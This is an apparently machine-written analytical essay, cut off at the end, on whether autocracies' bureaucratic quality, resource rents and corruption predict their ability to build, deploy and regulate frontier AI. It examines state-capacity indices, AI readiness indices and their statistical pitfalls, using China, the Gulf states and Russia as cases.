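# Does autocratic state capacity predict which governments can control advanced AI?

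## What it means for a government to control advanced AI

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions. An autocracy is a regime in which voters cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Some autocracies have far more state capacity than others. The question is whether we can predict how well an autocratic government can build, use and regulate the most capable AI systems from the quality of its bureaucracy, its dependence on income from oil and other resources, and the corruption of its ruling elite. There is little direct evidence, because very few countries build such systems and China is the only autocracy among them.

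### Models, chips and weights

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can write text and code, produce images and operate a computer, whereas older AI programs did one job each. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what systems can do, with no threshold for model size or training effort. Its definition includes agents built on the models, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. The standard rises as models improve, so a state that trained a 2024-class model today would have a useful tool but not frontier AI.

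An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers gather and clean a huge body of data, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Later rounds of training refine its skills and behaviour. All of this requires compute: specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the software and data centres that keep them running. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. It also finds that recent gains have come increasingly from later training and from extra compute when the model is used. A government that obtains a good model therefore still needs chips to use it well. US companies design most advanced chips (*Sovereign AI*, 2025). This lets the US government influence other countries'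 AI through export controls, its rules on what may be sold abroad.

Some developers keep the weights of their models secret and sell access to these closed models. Others publish the weights, and anyone with enough compute can download and run these open-weight models. In November 2025 an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A state with no AI company of its own can therefore have a fairly recent model for little more than the cost of running it. But no government can withdraw a model once its weights are public, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model.

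### Building, deploying and regulating

"Control" covers three abilities here, and a government can have one without the others.

A government can build advanced AI if organisations in its country, state-owned or private, train models near the frontier. The best evidence is a home-trained model that scores close to the world's best on tests that outsiders can repeat. China meets this standard. *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) lists Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba among the companies catching up with American rivals, and *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three American frontier firms. Adapting a foreign open-weight model does not count as building, though it can produce a respectable score under a national brand. Distillation, in which a new model learns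 by imitating the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to classify. A developer that relies on it shows real skill but still needs someone else's frontier model.

A state deploys AI when it uses it in administration, policing and the army. Signed contracts and pilot projects are weak evidence of deployment. Better evidence is that officials in many offices rely on a system every day, their own staff can keep it running, and it changes decisions about permits, suspects or targets. A state can do this with bought or borrowed models, so governments that will never build their own may still be able to deploy AI.

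Regulating advanced AI means making developers obey, up to and including stopping a model. Evidence of this is a company changing, delaying or pulling a model because officials told it to, preferably against its commercial interest. A statute alone is weak evidence. The World Internet Conference, whose writing group came largely from Chinese institutions, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness to govern frontier AI. More than half had relatively stable arrangements for laws, policies and ethical rules. Only about a fifth had them for limiting risks, restricting what systems may do and controlling their deployment, which are the measures closest to stopping a model. The assessment used only public information, which is a particular problem for autocracies, since a secretive government may enforce more than it discloses and another may publish rules it never applies.

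A shortage of staff is one reason a government can have rules for AI but not control it. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of writing on national control of AI, observes that regulators can hold strong legal powers but have too few qualified people to use them. An autocrat can close a company by decree, but needs people who can examine the system to decide which model to stop and to check that the company has stopped it.

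### Hosting a data centre, and making a model behave

Many governments describe their AI ambitions as "sovereign AI". *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) uses the term to mean the ability to govern important AI systems under national law while keeping enough freedom of action over data, compute, models and safety controls. It places this ability on a scale from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign suppliers. The most visible step towards sovereign AI is building a large data centre on national soil, which people can easily mistake for control.

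Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. They asked who operates each one, since the operator can keep records of what runs there, cut off a customer or answer a court order. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among projects described as serving AI. Operators from the host country accounted for 11% of value.

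This matters legally because a state has authority over both its territory and its own companies abroad, so a data centre run by a foreign company is subject to two governments. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Which government prevails in a dispute depends on enforcement, the company and treaties. The figures are rough because investment value stands in for computing power, data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, and projects worth 36% of the total had no identifiable operator. Even if all those projects had domestic operators, local operators would still have a slightly smaller share than American ones.

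Engineers use the word "control" differently. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines it as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including halting it, and defines "alignment" as a model's tendency to act in line with human intentions. These are technical problems that a government does not solve by controlling its companies, since a developer might follow every government order and still release a model that does things neither of them wanted. A model that works as intended might also belong to a firm that no government can discipline. The three abilities above concern only the relation between a state and the people who make and use AI.

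### Which governments count as autocracies

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's population living in the autocracies. It uses V-Dem, a large dataset built on the judgments of country experts, and divides autocracies into two groups. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but without enough freedom of expression and association, or enough fairness, for a real contest. China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are in the closed group. The electoral group includes Russia, but also some very well-run states, such as Singapore.

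That division concerns elections, but who holds power inside the regime probably matters more for how a bureaucracy behaves. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) provides the standard classification. It codes 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security services. Control lies with a ruling party in a party regime, a royal family in a monarchy, the officer corps in a military regime, and one leader and a narrow circle around him in a personalist regime. The dataset also includes hybrids, since a single ruler can strip a party or an army of its power without abolishing it.

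The coding ends in 2010, so classifying today's governments takes some judgment. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are clearly monarchies. Russia under Vladimir Putin fits the personalist description. China is a party regime, but Xi Jinping has taken so much authority for himself that it now has personalist features too.

The distinction matters for AI because large technical programmes take years. Geddes and colleagues note that personalist regimes lack institutions, such as a professional army or a well-developed party, that would outlast a change of regime. They also found that 69% of personalist leaders faced exile, prison or death after losing office, against 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes. A ruler facing those odds has a reason to prefer loyal officials to able ones, though this is an inference that the dataset does not test.

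### Three senses of "predict"

The weakest sense is a correlation across countries: states with more capacity tend to have more AI. A stronger one is a correlation that survives once wealth and size are taken into account. The strongest is a cause, so that improving the bureaucracy, with nothing else altered, would improve the country's AI. A simple equation shows how they differ:

$$A_i = \alpha + \beta C_i + \gamma W_i + \delta S_i + \varepsilon_i$$

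Here $A_i$ is some measure of AI in country $i$, $C_i$ is its state capacity, $W_i$ its wealth and $S_i$ its size, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon_i$ stands for everything else. If $\beta$ is positive when wealth and size are left out, capacity predicts AI in the weak sense. If $\beta$ stays clearly positive when they are included, countries with higher state capacity tend to be further ahead in AI than others of similar wealth and size. Neither result shows that $\beta$ is a causal effect, which would also require that nothing in $\varepsilon_i$ drives both capacity and AI (a history of war could) and that AI tools do not themselves strengthen the state.

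Controlling for wealth can also hide part of the effect under study, if a good bureaucracy made a country rich and that wealth then paid for its AI. A correlation's disappearance after such controls therefore weakens the claim but does not refute it.

The World Internet Conference's results are an example of the weak sense. The 13 high-income countries it assessed were better prepared to govern frontier AI than the rest, so income predicts readiness. But the eight upper-middle-income countries did about as well overall as the three poorer ones, and countries at the same overall level had quite different strengths. Income therefore doesn't fully explain readiness, and the assessment doesn't isolate a cause.

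China is the only autocracy near the frontier of AI, so no regression can separate the effects of its bureaucracy, population, ruling party, electronics industry and other distinctive traits. Statistical analysis is more useful for broader measures, such as general readiness for AI. Evidence about building frontier models has to come from comparable past projects and from close study of how particular countries got where they are.

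Which sense of "predict" matters depends on the user's purpose. An analyst who wants to guess which government will have capable AI in five years needs only a stable correlation. Someone who hopes to change the outcome, say by helping to train a country's civil servants or restricting what the country can buy, needs to know what causes it.

### The argument under test

The case for expecting state capacity to matter has four premises:

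1. Advanced AI needs a long, well-organised effort.
2. Capable bureaucracies supply that effort, or enable companies to make it.
3. Resource rents and elite corruption wear bureaucratic capacity down.
4. Money, purchases and foreign partners cannot replace it.

Advanced AI takes sustained organisation, given the data, specialised labour and compute that Bengio and colleagues list. But companies do most of the organising, so the premise depends heavily on what "enable" means. Officials may enable AI by expanding the power grid, funding universities, enforcing contracts or leaving a good firm alone. If all of these count, the premise would fit any country with good AI, whatever its officials had done. To be testable, it has to specify something that a capable bureaucracy did and a weak one would have failed to do. Tran calls the gap between having resources and being able to use them a "conversion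 problem", and a bureaucracy ought to make a difference roughly there.

Rents are state income earned by selling a resource such as oil rather than by taxing the population. A ruler who relies on them has less need for tax inspectors, company records and the administrative habits that come with both. Elite corruption, the use of high office for private gain, does damage by directing appointments and contracts to friends of the powerful. Both effects are tendencies, so a weak administration may still contain one excellent agency or state company, and that might be all a frontier model requires.

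The claim that money cannot replace capacity is the most open to challenge of the four. The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage*, written in 2024, describes how a state-funded institute in the UAE released Falcon, an open model that matched or beat models from Meta and Alphabet on several measures. Microsoft then bought a $1.5 billion stake in G42, the country's flagship AI company. The article credits authoritarian government itself, citing its demand for surveillance, loose rules on data and power to direct state funds. If that is right, autocracies should do well at AI with or without good bureaucracies. Still, one strong release in 2023 shows only that money can get a country started, and leading models have improved a great deal since. Of the twelve language systems that Bengio and colleagues gave as examples in early 2026, five are Chinese and none is from the Gulf,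 though this is only a hint because their list is not a ranking.

Part of the argument could also fail while the rest holds. If oil income does little harm to administration, bureaucratic capacity could still predict control of AI even if oil dependence does not. If money can substitute for capacity, oil income might even help. The answer may also differ between the three abilities, because regulating AI depends directly on competent officials, whereas building it could depend mainly on capital, talent and chips.

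In late 2026, China trains models close behind the American leaders. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, estimates the performance gap at about 3%. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a possible lag of up to nine months. Russia has its own language models, but none near the frontier. The UAE has capital, compute and a record of releasing open models, but it has no frontier model and depends on American companies for its best chips. Saudi Arabia mainly buys AI technology and hosts data centres operated by both American and Chinese companies.

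## State capacity and how it is measured in autocracies

A ruler can have almost unlimited power over his subjects and still run a state that gets very little done. In 1984 the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished despotic power from infrastructural power. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory.

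Rulers gain despotic power by removing anyone who could refuse them, such as independent judges or a parliament that controls the budget, and a coup can do this in a week. Infrastructural power usually takes decades to build because it depends on tax registers, censuses, roads and trained officials. A Danish government has to bargain with parliament and obey the courts, but its decisions are generally carried out in every town. A dictator may be free to order whatever he likes but have provincial officials who lack the staff or records to carry out his orders.

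Hanson (2018), in *State Capacity and the Resilience of Electoral Authoritarianism*, uses a similar distinction to sort regimes. State capacity is close to infrastructural power, and his measure of regime strength is close to despotic power but also includes how well organised the ruling group is. Indonesia between 1965 and 1998 had a dominant regime and a weak state, while South Korea between 1963 and 1987 had a capable state under a weaker regime. Malaysia was strong in both, and Haiti after 1990 in neither. These cases show that authoritarian rule and administrative ability do not always go together.

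### The Hanson-Sigman index

*Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021) is the most thorough attempt to measure state capacity for nearly every country. Hanson and Sigman define state capacity as the ability to perform the core functions of a modern state: defending against external threats, keeping internal order, providing the basic administration and infrastructure that an economy needs, and collecting revenue. They deliberately exclude despotic power because they treat it as a feature of the regime. They also avoid judging a state by results such as literacy or infant mortality, because a government may have chosen to spend its money elsewhere.

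Hanson and Sigman divide capacity into three dimensions. Extractive capacity is the ability to raise revenue, and coercive capacity is the ability to keep order and defend the territory. Administrative capacity covers skilled officials, record-keeping, monitoring and coordination, and is the same as "bureaucratic capacity" in the argument about AI. They chose 21 indicators of these dimensions. The table gives each indicator's correlation with the finished index, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

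| Dimension | Indicators and their correlation with the index |
|---|---|
| Extractive | V-Dem fiscal capacity (0.73); World Bank rating of revenue collection (0.67); tax revenue as a share of GDP (0.66); income taxes as a share of tax revenue (0.57); trade taxes as a share of tax revenue (−0.67) |
| Coercive | Law and order (0.77); monopoly on the use of force (0.74); military spending per person (0.70); authority over territory (0.66); age of the state (0.42); soldiers per 1,000 people (0.26); police per 1,000 people (0.03) |
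| Administrative | Statistical capacity (0.83); bureaucratic quality (0.81); rigorous and impartial administration (0.80); quality of public administration (0.74); budget management (0.71); administrative efficiency (0.70); information capacity (0.66); merit-based bureaucracy (0.59); frequency of censuses (0.59) |

Some of these measures are hard data, such as tax receipts, and others are expert ratings. Trade taxes have a negative sign because a customs post at a port is much easier to run than an income tax. The police figure is near zero, perhaps because weak or threatened rulers hire more police.

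No country has all 21 indicators in every year, so a simple average would not work. Hanson and Sigman treat capacity as a latent variable, meaning something real that we can observe only through its effects. Their final model is

$$x_{kit} = c_k + \lambda_k y_{it} + \varepsilon_{kit}$$

Here $x_{kit}$ is the value of indicator $k$ for country $i$ in year $t$, and $y_{it}$ is the country's unknown capacity in that year. The constant $c_k$ is the indicator's baseline, $\lambda_k$ is how strongly it responds to capacity, and $\varepsilon_{kit}$ is error. Estimating capacity this way is a bit like estimating students' ability when each has taken a different selection of exams. The overlap between selections makes it possible to estimate how hard each exam is and how strongly its scores depend on ability, and those estimates make the students comparable.

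The method is Bayesian. It starts from a loose assumption that capacity scores follow a bell curve around zero, and revises it using 94,135 data points. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of values for the unknowns, favouring those that fit the data well. This gives a range of plausible scores for each country and year. Half of all country-years have data on at least 12 indicators, and 99% have data on at least six.

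Hanson and Sigman also tried models with two and three separate dimensions, but the estimates did not converge, so they published a single score. They attribute this to the dimensions depending on each other, since taxes pay for soldiers and clerks, and collecting taxes requires both. This makes it hard to measure the bureaucracy separately. Still, three administrative indicators correlate most strongly with the score, and headcounts of soldiers and police correlate least, so the index probably measures administration more than force.

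The Hanson and Sigman index covers 177 states from 1960 to 2015, with scores from −2.31 to 2.96. QoG's *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of governance data, dates the original researchers' last update to December 2020. Our World in Data's *State Capacity Index* (2023) still ended in 2015 when checked in July 2026. The index therefore does not measure how any state has changed since modern language models appeared.

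### Does the index track real capacity?

Hanson and Sigman checked their scores in several ways. Singapore, which is not a democracy, ranked in the top 25 in 2015, so the index doesn't just measure democracy. The index also correlates at 0.91 with the World Bank's score for government effectiveness, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the two use some of the same expert ratings.

A better test uses returned mail. Alberto Chong and colleagues had sent ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries, and about 60% came back. Among countries of similar income, a score one point higher on the index was associated with about 21 percentage points more letters returned, and with a return about 69 days sooner. No minister supervises the return of letters, so it is a fair sample of a bureaucracy's routine work. A one-point difference was also associated with 0.11 more on the United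 Nations' 0-to-1 scale of readiness for digital government, again after adjusting for income. Of all the tests, this last one is the closest to the use of AI in administration.

They also used scores from 1960, or the earliest year available, to predict conditions in 2010. A country that scored one point higher at the start had about 12 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 and roughly 80% higher GDP per person, based on a coefficient of 0.59 for the logarithm of income. The article gives the income difference as 59%, but reading a log coefficient directly as a percentage is accurate only for small values. These estimates control for starting income, average level of democracy and tax revenue, but they are still correlations. Whatever gave a country a good administration in 1960 could also have made it rich later.

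The correlation between the index and the logarithm of GDP per person is 0.79. Capacity and wealth are distinct but overlap a lot, so any attempt to separate their effects on AI has to rely on the fairly small number of countries that have much more of one than the other.

China may be the most important of these. Dolan's *State Capacity and Liberal Democracy* (2021) built another index for 157 countries from ratings of government effectiveness, rates of crime and war, and national credit ratings. It shares no indicators with the Hanson-Sigman index but correlates with it at 0.91. China ranked 35th, but it exceeded the capacity expected for its income per person by more than any other country did.

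### The World Bank and V-Dem measures

The World Bank's score for government effectiveness is more up to date. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a measure of how people perceive public services, the civil service, how policy is made and implemented, and the credibility of a government's decisions. The wider project covers more than 200 economies from 1996 to 2024. It draws on 35 sources, of which 14 survey households or firms and the rest collect expert judgments. Its statisticians rescale every answer to a 0–1 scale, average the relevant answers within each source, then use a statistical model to extract what the sources have in common.

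Until recently, users often relied on percentile ranks, which show how a country compares with others but not whether countries as a whole have improved or declined. The World Bank's *WDI Quarterly Update* (2026) reports that scores from 0 to 100, anchored to fixed benchmark countries, have replaced these ranks. Older figures on a scale from about −2.5 to 2.5 still circulate widely.

V-Dem's measure of rigorous and impartial administration is narrower, and is based on country experts' ratings of how far public officials respect the law. The ratings range from rampant arbitrary or biased administration to officials generally respecting the law fully, according to *The State Capacity Dataset*, the appendix to Hanson and Sigman's article. This probably measures capacity well enough in democracies, but it may not in autocracies, because an administration that carries out an arbitrary order quickly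 and completely has a great deal of infrastructural power but deserves a low score on V-Dem's scale. Hanson, citing the political scientist Keith Darden, makes the related point that bribery can coexist with a stable chain of command, and that such a state may serve its rulers perfectly well.

The best measure of state capacity depends on the kind of control over AI. Regulation that companies can plan around needs officials who apply rules consistently, which V-Dem's question measures directly. A surveillance programme needs obedience and good records, but it can work even if its officials routinely ignore the law.

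### What goes wrong in autocracies

Hanson and Sigman warn that an expert's rating of bureaucratic quality may partly reflect knowledge of the country's growth. This could make the argument about AI circular. Someone who rated the Chinese or Emirati administration in 2025 had probably read about Chinese models and Emirati data centres, and may have given a higher mark because of them. If so, the rating would appear to predict AI success only because the success came first. The age of the Hanson-Sigman scores is an advantage here, since experts in 2015 could not have been influenced by AI models that did not yet exist.

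Secrecy distorts the scores in both directions. A government that censors reports of failed projects looks more capable than it is, and citizens may not tell an interviewer what they think of officials. Jiang and colleagues say this reticence affects expert assessments less than surveys. They also exclude any indicator that a national government alone produces, so a ministry can't inflate its own score. But the indicator most closely tied to the Hanson-Sigman index is the World Bank's statistical capacity score, which depends heavily on whether a country reports its figures regularly and in standard formats. A state that keeps excellent records on its population but publishes little could score poorly on it.

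Tax indicators can also mislead, because a low share of income tax may reflect a political choice rather than weak capacity. A high share does suggest a capable state, since collecting income tax takes records and inspectors. Batson (2022), in *State capacity and the income tax*, found that individual income tax made up 4.8% of China's tax revenue, a smaller share than in Nicaragua or Mali. This doesn't show that China's government is less capable than Mali's, because China has chosen to exempt most poorer people and tolerate evasion by richer ones. Value-added tax, which also takes serious administration, brings in 30.2% of China's tax revenue, against an average of 20.3% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Chinese state also raises a lot of money outside the tax system, through land sales and state companies.

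This criticism applies less to the Hanson-Sigman index, because its income-tax indicator also includes taxes on company profits and is only one of 21 indicators. However, the index's model assumes that each indicator means the same thing in every country and year, so it cannot account for the fact that a low income-tax share in China is a matter of policy.

Oil makes this worse because the index's figure for tax revenue excludes resource income, so a Gulf monarchy that relies on oil and taxes lightly looks like a state that can't tax. V-Dem's fiscal capacity indicator ranks states that rely mainly on resource income below those that rely on taxes, whatever the quality of their officials. A finding that oil states have low capacity would therefore partly reflect how these measures are defined. Dolan's index probably has the opposite bias, because it uses credit ratings, and lenders favor borrowers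 with large reserves.

The Gulf scores are also unstable. Hanson and Sigman's plots place the UAE 39th in 1990, 89th in 2000 and 37th in 2010. A changing mix of indicators seems a more likely cause than an Emirati civil service that collapsed and recovered within twenty years, though the appendix doesn't discuss the case.

A national score also averages over agencies that may have little in common, so it hides what researchers call pockets of efficiency, the excellent agencies or state companies inside weak administrations. Only one of Hanson and Sigman's 21 indicators, a rating by James Rauch and Peter Evans, specifically covers the agencies that steer the economy. It measures whether these agencies hire on merit and offer long careers, but Hanson and Sigman could use it for just 34 countries, and it ends in 1990.

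### Ten autocracies compared

The next table shows the Hanson-Sigman index and the World Bank's score for ten autocracies. The ranks come from the order in which Hanson and Sigman plot 165 states for 2010. Differences between neighbouring ranks mean little because the plausible ranges overlap.

The World Bank column uses scores that other websites have republished on the older scale, so it allows only rough comparisons. HistorySaid's page *China* gives the figures for China, Singapore, Qatar and the UAE. It labels them 2025, but the World Bank's series ends in 2024. The same site's pages *Belarus* and *United States* give the scores for Belarus in 2023 and Saudi Arabia in 2015. The table converts the scores for Russia and Iran from BioDB's *Government Effectiveness*, which has its own scale from 0 to 100.

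| Country | Regime by V-Dem's definitions | Hanson-Sigman rank, 2010 | World Bank government effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | 22 | 2.26 (1st) |
| Qatar | Closed autocracy | 29 | 1.50 (14th) |
| UAE | Closed autocracy | 37 | 1.57 (11th) |
| Belarus | Near the line | 44 | −0.99 (172nd, 2023) |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 52 | about −0.7 |
| Kazakhstan | Electoral autocracy | 53 | – |
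| China | Closed autocracy | 67 | 0.68 (53rd) |
| Vietnam | Closed autocracy | 76 | – |
| Iran | Near the line | 85 | about −0.9 |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | 94 | 0.15 (80th, 2015) |

Belarus and Iran hold presidential elections but bar serious rivals, so whether they count as closed or electoral autocracies depends on how strictly one interprets "multiparty".

The Blavatnik School of Government's *Blavatnik Index of Public Administration* (2024), which compares civil services using 82 data points, also ranks Singapore first. Qatar and the UAE do well on both the Blavatnik and World Bank measures, although Qatar's World Bank score fluctuates. HistorySaid's *Qatar* gives a score of 1.20 and 28th place for 2023, well below the newer figure.

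The measures differ most on Belarus. It ranked above Russia and China in 2010 on an index that gives weight to order, territorial control and taxation, but it ranks near the bottom of the world on perceptions of services and policy. Some of that gap may reflect real change, since the mass protests in 2020 and the sanctions that followed could have damaged the country's administration as well as its reputation.

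The disagreement over Russia and China matters more here. On the Hanson-Sigman index, Russia stood 15 places above China in 2010. The World Bank's more recent scores put China far ahead. So does Dolan, who places Russia just below the world average using data from before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The difference in dates explains part of this disagreement, and the treatment of taxes may explain some of the rest. But a researcher forecasting which of the two would build better AI would have picked Russia using the Hanson-Sigman ranks and China using the World Bank's scores, so a claim that holds on only one of these measures deserves little confidence.

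Saudi Arabia is also hard to place. It ranks last of the ten on the Hanson-Sigman index, behind Iran, but Dolan groups it with Qatar, Kuwait and the UAE and finds that the group's capacity roughly matches China's. The World Bank figure is in between, but it dates from 2015. A light tax system would lower Saudi Arabia's Hanson-Sigman score even if its officials were doing their jobs well, so its true position is probably somewhat better than 94th.

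### Which autocracies have capable states

Democracies have more capable states on average. Dolan found a correlation of 0.89 between state capacity and liberal democracy, and no autocracy in his data had higher state capacity than the best democracies. The correlation partly reflects how researchers measure capacity and democracy. Dolan's scores for administrative capacity, limited government and good market institutions correlate with each other at 0.90 or more, and he admits that they are hard to tell apart. The Hanson-Sigman index, which is designed to separate capacity from regime type more fully, correlates at only 0.55 with a standard measure of democracy.

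In a 2008 article, Hanna Bäck and Axel Hadenius followed countries over time and found a J-shaped relation between democracy and state capacity. Starting from a harsh autocracy, a little more democracy goes with slightly lower administrative capacity. In the middle of the scale, democracy makes no clear difference, and at high levels, more democracy goes with much higher capacity. They argue that officials need supervision, which a strict autocracy can provide from above, through the party or the ruler's inspectors, and a full democracy provides from below, through voters and the press. A half-open regime may have weakened supervision from above before developing it from below.

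Dolan's data, collected more than a decade later, similarly show that among the least free countries, those with slightly more freedom tend to have lower capacity. But his figures cover a single point in time, and the pattern could arise because war-torn countries with some political competition are being compared with orderly dictatorships. It doesn't show that an autocracy that allows more freedom will lose its ability to govern.

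In 2011, Nicholas Charron and Victor Lapuente tried to explain why some autocracies are much better administered than others. They argued that a ruling party has to listen to more people than a king or a general does, so administration in single-party regimes improves as citizens grow richer and start to want reliable government more than immediate handouts. In monarchies and military regimes, they argued, the quality of administration depends mainly on how long the ruler expects to stay in power, because a good civil service takes a long time to produce benefits. This fits the suspicion that personalist rulers, who often end up in exile or prison, have little reason to build one.

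Hanson suggests that one reason is how rulers hold on to power. Some win support by delivering growth and services, which requires professional officials. Others rely on a show of dominance, for which they need police and money. A professional bureaucracy gets in their way because its rules make it harder for them to penetrate. Both kinds of ruler may want AI, but only the first will already have built an administration suited to running it.

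An analyst cannot infer a state's capacity from its regime type. Qatar and Saudi Arabia are neighbouring monarchies that depend on oil and gas, but they ranked 65 places apart in 2010.

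## What cross-national statistics on AI show

State capacity scores exist for nearly every country, so a natural test is to compare them with a measure of AI. Most published work uses AI readiness indices, which are composite scores of how prepared a country is to use and govern AI. These indices cover far more countries than a count of AI models could, but they measure preparation rather than results, and some count good government as part of readiness.

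### What the readiness indices measure

Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) compiled the latest Government AI Readiness Index for the consultancy Oxford Insights. It scores 195 countries on 69 indicators in six groups: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index (AIPI) covers 174 countries as of 2023. It averages four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The IMF says its index measures readiness to adopt AI, not leadership in inventing it, and advises against using it to rank countries.

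Oxford Insights' 2025 Government AI Readiness Index ranks the United States first. Among the autocracies, Singapore is 7th, China 8th, Saudi Arabia 15th and the UAE 19th, while Russia is 49th and Belarus 121st. China's rank has been unstable, falling from around 15th in 2023 to 23rd in 2024 before rising in 2025. Part of that rise may come from a change in method. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services, while the 2025 edition measures how far it can harness AI to benefit the public.

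Iida and colleagues believe that China's true position is higher still, because outsiders can see so little of what its government does. China's score for public sector adoption supports this view. It is 49 out of 100, below Iran's 51 and Russia's 70, and probably reflects what Chinese officials publish more than what they use.

### Comparing countries with each other, and with themselves

The most direct evidence on readiness and government comes from Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, in *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, published in July 2026. They first checked whether five measures agree: the 2023 Oxford index, the IMF index, a composite of Stanford University's AI statistics, the United Nations' index of e-government and the number of broadband subscriptions. Their test was Cronbach's alpha, which in its standardised form is

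$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\bar{r}}$$

The five measures have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That implies an average correlation of about 0.73 between pairs of measures. However, two of the five are not about AI. The e-government index combines online public services with telecoms and education, and broadband subscriptions measure only internet access. The agreement therefore suggests that AI readiness indices mostly track general digital development.

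The article also reports cross-sectional regressions, which compare countries at one point in time. Countries one standard deviation higher in readiness scored roughly 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations higher on governance outcomes such as e-government. The link remained after adjusting for income per person, population and region. Readiness also correlated at about 0.65 with political stability. The strongest result is uncertain because the article reports 0.82 for both the standardised coefficient and the share of variance explained. In a regression with one predictor, the share should equal the square of the coefficient, so either the coefficient is nearer 0.9 or the share is nearer 0.67.

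A cross-section can't isolate AI from everything else that distinguishes Denmark from Chad. A fixed-effects panel goes some way towards this by following the same countries over several years:

$$y_{it} = \beta x_{i,t-1} + \mu_i + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

In this study, $y_{it}$ is a governance score for country $i$ in year $t$, and $x_{i,t-1}$ is the country's AI readiness a year earlier. $\mu_i$ accounts for everything about the country that stays the same, such as its geography or colonial history, and $\tau_t$ accounts for whatever happened to all countries that year. The regression therefore tests whether a country's governance improved more than usual the year after its AI readiness did.

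Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues found no clear effect in their main model, which used about 495 observations from 177 countries between 2019 and 2023 and had coefficients close to zero. They also looked at the years before and after each country adopted its first national AI strategy, and again found no clear effect. They describe their results as associations and make no causal claim.

This is weak evidence against a link between state capacity and AI. The panel tests whether readiness improves governance, whereas the argument about autocracies requires that governance improve AI. Government quality also changes slowly, so it varies little over the five years of data. The UN publishes its e-government index every two years, and the panel fills each gap year with the previous year's value. The "2023" score that readiness in 2022 was supposed to predict was therefore a 2022 score.

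They also tested the reverse, setting 2023 readiness against 2022 e-government, and found no significant relationship. They take this as a sign that readiness doesn't simply follow governance. But the forward test found no significant relationship either, so the panel data don't support one direction over the other.

### How much of the correlation is built in

The readiness indices contain measures of government quality, which is a more basic problem for the cross-sectional link. UCLA's *Data Critique*, a review of Oxford's 2024 edition, lists the Worldwide Governance Indicators and the UN's e-government survey among the index's sources. The table shows the main overlaps.

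| Index | Component | Connection to state capacity |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, 2023 | Government effectiveness | The World Bank score that researchers often use to measure capacity |
| IMF, 2023 | Online public services | Depends on administrative ability |
| Oxford, 2024 | Worldwide Governance Indicators | The family of scores that includes government effectiveness |
| Oxford, 2024 | UN e-government survey | Depends on administrative ability |
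| Oxford, 2025 | Policy capacity | Ability to design, fund and carry out AI policy |
| Oxford, 2025 | Governance | Ability to apply rules in the public sector and support compliance |
| Oxford, 2025 | Public sector adoption | Ability to expand successful AI projects, judged partly by e-government |
| Oxford, 2025 | Resilience | Ability to monitor and manage social and security risks |

The IMF index also pairs government effectiveness with "voice and accountability", a World Bank score for political freedom and citizens' say in choosing their government. An autocracy loses points on this whatever the state of its AI. Oxford's index also takes rights and freedoms into account. Comparing democracies with autocracies on either index therefore partly measures how democratic the countries are.

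Simple arithmetic shows how much correlation an overlap can create. Suppose an index gives a weight $w$ to state capacity and the rest to something completely unrelated, with both parts varying equally between countries. The correlation between the index and capacity is then

$$r = \frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}}$$

The pair just described is one of two indicators in the IMF's regulation dimension, so it makes up about one-eighth of the whole index. That overlap alone would create a correlation of only 0.14. If capacity made up half of an index, the correlation would be 0.71. The overlap is a modest problem for the IMF's index and potentially a serious one for Oxford's. Actual readiness and capacity are probably correlated, but the published correlations overstate how strongly.

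Overlap can also make a panel study look much more successful than it is. *Policy, Governance, and Technology* used fixed effects to analyze data from 155 countries from 2020 to 2024 and, unlike the previous panel, found strong results. Human capital, data availability, infrastructure and innovation capacity best predicted AI readiness. Leadership vision, governance ethics and adaptability also had significant positive effects.

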